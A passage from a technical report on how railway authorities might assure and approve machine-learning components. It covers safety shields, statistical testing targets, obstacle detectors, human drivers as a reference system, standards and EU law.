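| Yes | Yes, except for stop signals | 80.4% | 247.0 |
| Yes | Yes | 63.0% | 216.8 |

The two perfect scores are worthless because the network kept reporting stop signals that did not exist, and the train halted at the first one before it reached a real signal. Applying the zero-failure rule to these 500 runs would give an upper bound of 0.6% on the probability of danger per run, even though the train does not do its job.

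Adding the checker to the shield reduced the share of safe runs from 82.8% to 63.0%. The checker removed every false detection, but it also rejected many correct ones. In some runs, the network correctly detected a signal that permitted movement before the signal changed back to stop. If the checker rejected the correct detection of the stop signal, the shield did not intervene again, because it had already accepted a detection at that position, and the train could run past the signal.

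When Gruteser and colleagues exempted stop signals from the checker, the result was 80.4%. With only 500 runs in each case, the difference from 82.8% could easily be chance. Most of the harm therefore came from letting the checker overrule a report of danger. A safeguard that can only make the train more cautious, such as train protection, cannot cause this kind of failure.

Even the best useful configuration led to danger in 17.2% of runs, which is far above any railway target. However, this is weak evidence about train protection, because the shield had a map of where the signals were but relied on the network alone for whether they showed stop. It therefore had no independent source for the information that matters most. Gruteser and colleagues also note that their network was imperfect and that they sampled images rather than simulating real train rides.

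### Checking what the network proposes

*Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs* (Lecomte, 2025) describes another safety layer that checks a network's output. The network proposes the path of the track ahead, and a controller developed with the B method checks that path against physical and geometric constraints. The work is a proof of concept and does not address full certification.

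CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) presents the same approach, based on a study the company conducted for the International Union of Railways. The controller checks properties such as the gauge and curvature of the path. CLEARSY argues that safety then depends only on the controller, so nobody has to justify how the network works.

That argument holds only if every output that passes the checks is safe. The neighbouring track also has the right gauge and a plausible curvature, so an output that picks the wrong track could pass. These geometric properties also don't show whether a person is standing between the rails. The checks can reject many bad outputs, but someone still has to measure how often a dangerous one passes.

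### Learned traffic control above an interlocking

Routing suits the separation better, because the interlocking gets its information from the track equipment and checks every request. In *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations*, Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026) trained one network to decide when trains enter the line and another to route them. In a simulator with 7 to 80 trains, nearly twice as many trains reached their destinations as with simple rules or a single network. Fewer than 5% of trains deadlocked, meaning they could not move for the rest of the simulation.

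Castagna and colleagues state that they did not consider safety. This is reasonable if a conventional interlocking handles it. A deadlock rate of 5% would be a serious operating problem, but the deadlocked trains would be standing still on track that the interlocking has reserved for them.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Capacity and Traffic Management System*, from the German rail-sector initiative Digitale Schiene Deutschland, describes prototypes of such a system that control simulated trains on a small part of the network. The initiative plans to use the system on the main line of the Stuttgart S-Bahn from 2029, at grade 2. Digital interlockings and ETCS, without lineside signals, will provide the conventional layer.

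A learned dispatcher could still affect safety indirectly. It might request routes in sequences that human signallers never used, and so trigger an interlocking fault that years of service had not revealed. A clean service record under human signallers would then be weaker evidence that the interlocking is safe. A proof that covers every reachable state would not have this weakness.

### Obstacles on open track

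No conventional layer detects a person or a fallen tree on open track. In the freight-train design of Peleska and colleagues, an interlocking allocates the routes, and conventional train protection slows the train when the detector reports an obstacle. The detector is the train protection's only source of information about obstacles, so the train protection does nothing if the detector misses one. The detector therefore has to meet the whole target of 10⁻⁷ per hour, and showing that it does requires long tests or unproven claims of independence.

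At grade 2, a driver still watches the line and a learned detector can assist. Braband and Schäbe expect that an assistance system normally needs no SIL if a human can always override it. But a driver who has come to rely on the detector may react late.

### The cost in needless stops

With a limit of one miss in 1,000, the layer would stop two trains a day across the fleet. These trains had to stop anyway, so the main drawback is harsh braking. False alarms are likely to be more disruptive. If trains pass 30 proceed signals for every stop signal, and the reader mistakes one in 1,000 proceed signals for a stop signal, the fleet makes 60 needless stops a day. The layer indirectly helps reduce these stops, because it permits a looser limit on misses, which lets developers tune the reader for fewer false alarms.

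The layer can also brake too early. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) calls a shield "minimally intervening" if it overrides the learned controller only when disturbances could otherwise take the system beyond the shield's ability to keep it safe. How often the shield intervenes depends on the disturbances the engineers assume. If they allow for rails so slippery that the brakes are half as effective, the train in the earlier example needs almost 1,200 metres to stop from 100 km/h. On dry rails, a layer with that setting would interrupt a controller that planned to start braking 900 metres before the stopping point, although the train could have stopped easily. A less cautious setting would avoid these interventions but fail more often when the rails are slippery.

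### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme that extends a similar design to other fields. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" that allows an AI system to act only within agreed safety limits. AI would help experts build a mathematical model of the system's surroundings and state what counts as harm. It would then search for a proof that the probability of harm stays below a set bound, and a simple, verified program would check that proof. If the high-performance controller failed the safety check, a backup controller with lower performance but stronger guarantees would take over.

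In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the selection of a team for the machine-learning part. Dalrymple explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably soon acquire the necessary abilities without a dedicated team. The second thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), redirects the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and gives priority to cybersecurity. A main controller with a monitor and backup remains one possible application, and Ammann lists transport routing and signalling among the potential fields.

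Railways have two advantages that many of these fields lack. First, train protection needs only a simple model, mainly of speed, position and braking. A gatekeeper for an electricity grid needs a model of a much larger system, and its proof holds only as far as that model is right. Second, a train can use stopping as its backup, which is usually safe. A grid operator cannot simply switch off the supply, so the backup controller would have to keep the grid running and would need a demanding safety case of its own.

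## What evidence do railway authorities accept for learned components?

A safety layer can loosen the failure-rate limit on a learned component to a level that can be tested, but an authority still has to accept the evidence. Under the EU regulation on the common safety method, a company can show that a risk is acceptable through a recognised code of practice, comparison with an existing reference system, explicit risk estimation, or a combination of these.

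### Which routes a learned component can use

*Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) found no generally accepted rules for safety-critical machine learning in railways or any other industry. A safety argument therefore cannot rely on a code of practice for the learned component itself, although existing codes can still cover some hazards around it.

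In Europe's Rail's *D8.3* (2025), a safety analysis from the EU's rail research partnership, engineers from suppliers and railways applied these routes to the functions that would replace the driver on main lines at automation grades 3 and 4. They left perception to a separate study. Codes of practice covered a few hazards. For example, the ETCS specifications fully control speeding and running past the end of a movement authority, provided the input data are correct. The engineers found no suitable reference system for any hazard, because driverless metros operate in such different conditions. Most hazards therefore needed explicit risk estimation.

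For that estimate, the engineers started from the European design targets and relaxed them wherever an independent barrier reduced the risk. For instance, if the holding brake fails to apply at a platform, the train rolls away only if the track slopes. If one platform in ten sloped enough, the brake function could fail ten times as often for the same risk.

The designers had assumed that the automatic driving module needed no SIL, as at grade 2, where a driver watches the line. The safety engineers could not confirm this for grades 3 and 4, which have no driver. They concluded that some of the module's functions need a SIL unless the designers add independent barriers or let another safety-related module supervise the outputs. A supplier therefore cannot assume that a learned controller needs no SIL at these grades.

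### The driver as a reference system

In *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, Tagiew and Balaji (2025) argue that a human driver can serve as the reference system. They work at a research centre within Germany's Federal Railway Authority, but their paper is not the authority's official position. The regulation requires a reference system to have an acceptable safety record, still qualify for approval, have similar functions and interfaces, and work in similar operational and environmental conditions. Tagiew and Balaji note that "similar" does not mean identical, so engineers can compare one function at a time. They treat a colour camera as similar to the human eye. A system with different sensors would have to reach the same level of safety through another reference system or one of the other two routes.

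A public dataset intended to support such comparisons contains 711 reactions by 43 qualified drivers in two simulators. The drivers travelled at 40, 100 or 160 km/h, either by sight without train protection, with the older German protection system PZB, or with ETCS. Orange or brown cubes, 90 or 180 centimetres wide, appeared on or beside straight track about 800 metres ahead. The drivers sounded the horn when they saw a cube, and knew that they did not have to brake.

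The paper presents the reaction times as 35 histograms, one for each combination of conditions, with only 15 to 25 reactions in each and no averages. Engineers could still use the data to set a time limit for a detector. With the braking assumed in the earlier example, a train at 100 km/h needs 635 metres to stop. If an obstacle appears 800 metres ahead, the detector has about six seconds to report it. At 160 km/h the train needs about 1,540 metres, so even an instant reaction would not prevent a collision.

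Setting a statistical target also requires a miss rate, and Tagiew and Balaji state that neither the project report nor the cleaned data contain one. If every driver completed every route, 756 cubes appeared and the dataset lacks reactions to 45 of them. If all 45 were misses, the drivers missed 6% of the cubes. Some of the missing reactions were probably lost recordings, because exactly 23 of the 25 drivers at one simulator have a reaction in all eight PZB conditions. The drivers may also have been unusually alert, since on some routes a cube appeared every three or four minutes.

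Tagiew and Balaji also collect detection distances from earlier studies. The last column of the table adds the highest speed from which a train could stop within each distance, with the same braking as before.

| What the driver had to see | Typical distance at detection | Train can stop from |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a safety jacket, daytime | 400 m | 78 km/h |
| Person, daytime | 240 m | 59 km/h |
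| Person or car at night | Under 60 m | Under 26 km/h |
| Fallen tree, from accident records | 60 m | 26 km/h |
| Fallen rock, from accident records | 30 m | 17 km/h |

The accident records probably make drivers look worse than they are, because they leave out drivers who see a tree early enough to stop. But the field experiments suggest that drivers on faster lines often see a person too late to stop.

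### When "as good as a driver" needs less testing

A comparison with drivers reduces testing only if drivers fail more often than the absolute target allows, because a higher permitted failure rate takes fewer tests to demonstrate. If drivers missed one stop signal in 100,000, a signal reader held to the same rate would need 300,000 failure-free approaches. The fleet would complete these in 150 days, instead of the 41 years needed for the absolute target. The comparison would not reduce testing if drivers missed only one signal in ten million.

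The driver's miss rate is itself an estimate, so more testing is needed. Suppose drivers miss 10 of 10,000 obstacles in a trial. At 97.5% confidence, their true miss rate could be as low as 4.8 × 10⁻⁴. Showing at the same confidence that a detector is at least that good would take about 7,700 obstacles without a miss, compared with the 3,000 needed for a fixed limit of one in 1,000 at 95% confidence.

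The saving is largest where drivers often fail. Tagiew and Balaji cite an analysis of accident data from an undisclosed European region, which found that drivers can avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% interval 16% to 40%) and 12% across all conditions. If a detector would avoid 60% of such collisions in good visibility, testing it on about 60 independent scenarios would give it a more than 90% chance of beating the upper end of the drivers' interval. But the scenarios would need the same mix as the accident data, including obstacles that appear too late for anyone to react.

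Thomas and Conrad note that simple approaches assume one human error per 1,000 hours. They conclude from the accident analysis that engineers need to reconsider how they use the driver as a reference.

A detector could match drivers on average and still miss people in orange jackets, whom almost every driver would see, so it should match drivers in each listed condition as well. The comparison also has to include the same train protection for both, because that protection has contributed to the drivers' safety record.

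### The target for obstacle detection

Europe's Rail classifies collisions and derailments of passenger trains as catastrophic, so explicit risk estimation could start from a maximum failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Most published proposals for obstacle detection allow much higher rates.

Gleirscher and colleagues take their freight-train target of 10⁻⁷ per hour from Rangra and colleagues' *Risk And Safety Analysis Of Main Line Autonomous Train Operation* (2018). They say that the German research project ATO-RISK also proposed SIL 3 as the strictest level, and described technical and operating conditions under which a lower SIL might be enough. They expect any official target to be no stricter than this. They call 10⁻⁷ a SIL 3 target, although EN 50129 puts exactly 10⁻⁷ at the strict end of SIL 2.

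Thomas and Conrad report that a 2023 risk analysis by Braband and others arrived at SIL 1 for some automated driving functions and up to SIL 3 in exceptional cases. Building on that work, the German research project safe.trAIn considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate for a driverless regional train.

A 1% limit on missed obstacles can be compatible with a strict hourly rate if obstacles are rare. Suppose a train meets a dangerous obstacle once in 100,000 hours. Missing 1% of them gives 10⁻⁷ hazards per hour. The invented fleet runs 730,000 hours a year, so one year with no more than two such obstacles would support the assumed frequency at 97.5% confidence. About 370 independent test obstacles, which could be staged, would support the 1% limit at the same confidence if none were missed. Together, the two results would support the hourly rate at 95% confidence.

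The freight-train calculation uses two events a day, including degraded images, and at that rate the same 1% would give 8 × 10⁻⁴ hazards per hour. The argument over the target therefore depends heavily on how often dangerous obstacles occur. Thomas and Conrad think that better data on this, together with the evidence on drivers, could substantially reduce the requirements if authorities and the public accept it. Measuring obstacle frequency seems a sounder way to reduce testing than assuming that several networks fail independently, because railways can count obstacles. But they would have to count them on the lines where the trains will run, since a forest line has more fallen trees than a city line.

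### The safe.trAIn safety case

The safe.trAIn project built and assessed an example safety case for the obstacle detector on its driverless regional train. The project listed 22 AI-specific concerns and tried to show that developers had dealt with each one. The table groups the concerns by the kind of evidence used. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes the lessons from this work.

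| Evidence | Concerns | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements on the data or the model | 7 | Wrong labels, unrepresentative data, lack of robustness |
| Reviews, documents and established development practice | 8 | Model design, choice of data sources, definition of the operational domain |
| Tests of the integrated system | 2 | Speed on the train's computer, performance in the field |
| No sufficient demonstration | 4 | Rare cases, uncertainty, synthetic images, changes in the data |
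| Judged irrelevant | 1 | Changes over time in the obstacles themselves |

Some of the measurements still rely on judgement, because experts have to decide whether a result is good enough. For example, *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) derives ten requirements from three of its safety concerns for the network that finds the track in camera images. Seven compare a number with a threshold, such as a limit on the difference in performance between real and synthetic images, but the paper gives no values for the thresholds. The other three require a labelling process that follows quality guidelines, a knowledge test for the people who label the images, and an approved argument that deliberate attacks on the network need no testing because they are very unlikely.

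None of the seven numbers is a failure rate. The main measure divides the area where the network's marked track overlaps the correct track by the total area the two cover. If the network marks 999 images perfectly and misses the track completely in one, its average score is an excellent 0.999. Its miss rate of one in 1,000 is ten times better than the project's 1% only if each image represents an independent encounter. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unclear how a measurement on one component relates to the safety of the whole train, and want a team of safety, AI and railway experts to judge the evidence.

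The four concerns that lack a sufficient demonstration matter particularly for a bound on rare failures. Zeller and Schnitzer say that developers still need methods to identify rare cases within the operational domain and to detect unfamiliar scenes reliably in service. They also know of no publication that adequately shows that synthetic images can substitute for real ones. The safety case gives an assessor a useful list of what to check, but it doesn't show that the detector meets even the 1% limit.

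### What the French safety authority wants to know

France's national railway safety authority, EPSF, set out its own questions about learned components in 2024. *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, by Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues, explains that EPSF authorises whole vehicles or fixed installations, never a learned component alone. The supplier must therefore show how the train uses the component's output.

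In one example, a train's detector reports a person, an animal, a tree, a rock, smoke or nothing. The train makes an emergency stop for the first four, but accelerates to the maximum permitted speed through smoke to get away from a possible fire. Mistaking a person for a tree does not affect safety because the train still brakes, but mistaking a person for smoke could be fatal. An overall accuracy score would count both errors equally, so a statistical test should count only the errors that make the train do something dangerous.

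Boucault and colleagues derive four requirements:

- The supplier must determine and demonstrate the component's accuracy within a stated area of use, such as a range of speeds, light and weather.
- Someone must monitor whether that accuracy lasts as sensors age and the railway changes.
- Investigators must be able to reproduce what the component did in an accident, using the same version and recorded inputs.
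- Operators must have the skills and tools to question its output.

They consider a formal proof of accuracy difficult at present and assume that the safety demonstration will include statistics. They leave open how many tests are enough for a given safety target and how to show that the training data represent real conditions. The zero-failure rule gives the number of tests once the parties agree on a target, a confidence level and what counts as an independent test. Showing that the training data are representative is harder, for the same reasons that the operational profile was difficult to measure. They also ask whether suppliers must freeze learning before service. A statistical bound requires this, because it applies only to the version tested.

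The French authority and the safe.trAIn project agree that the assessment has to cover data, training and use in service as well as code. Boucault and colleagues are more cautious about change, warning that a new housing for signal lamps could give a network inputs unlike its training data, whereas safe.trAIn assumes that obstacles will stay much the same. Both positions are reasonable for their own examples, and the French one applies to the signal reader.

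### Standards and law

The general safety standard IEC 61508 gives suppliers of learned components little help. Milburn and Erskine (2019), in *Digital Train Control*, report that it advises against AI above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation either way at SIL 1. CENELEC's railway software standard is slightly stricter and marks AI "Not Recommended" from SIL 1 upward.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, gives guidance on using AI in safety functions. According to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, it divides an AI system's work into acquiring data, deriving knowledge from them and producing outputs, and recommends safeguards in the surrounding design and monitoring in service. It also notes that code coverage in testing reveals little about a trained model. The third part of a more detailed series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was at the committee stage in April 2026, and Lefebvre Renard and colleagues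 described the series as unfinished that September. They conclude that existing laws and standards do not give clear guidelines for safety-critical AI on railways.

Before proposing ANSI/UL 4600 for their obstacle detector, Gleirscher and colleagues used it to evaluate a design for autonomous metro and freight trains on open lines. They judged that certifying the whole system was feasible, but their evaluation was only qualitative.

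Lefebvre Renard and colleagues place many railway applications in the high-risk category of the EU AI Act, which brings requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight. Slides from safe.trAIn (2025) do the same for AI-based train perception. However, most of these requirements do not apply directly to safety components of trains, because the Act lists the railway interoperability directive in Section B of Annex I. Instead, the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes technical rules under that directive. The requirements include an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but no failure rate.

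### Approvals so far

No railway authority appears to have publicly approved a learned component for a SIL 3 or SIL 4 function. This is consistent with Lefebvre Renard and colleagues' account that the industry keeps AI out of safety-critical functions, although they give one manufacturer's view. Outsiders could also miss an approval, because authorities such as the French one authorise the whole vehicle.

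Trials have gone further than approvals. Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026) reports tests of driverless stabling, in which trains move to and from their parking tracks without a driver. The train slowed for a person in a zone near the track and stopped for one on or very close to it. When the perception system failed, the train braked and stayed stopped until the system recovered. In good daylight the system detected people at about 50 to 70 metres, far enough to stop a train travelling at about 24 to 29 km/h with the braking assumed earlier. Drivers in the German field experiments saw a person at 240 metres. The system's range may be adequate in a yard where trains move slowly, but not on a main line.
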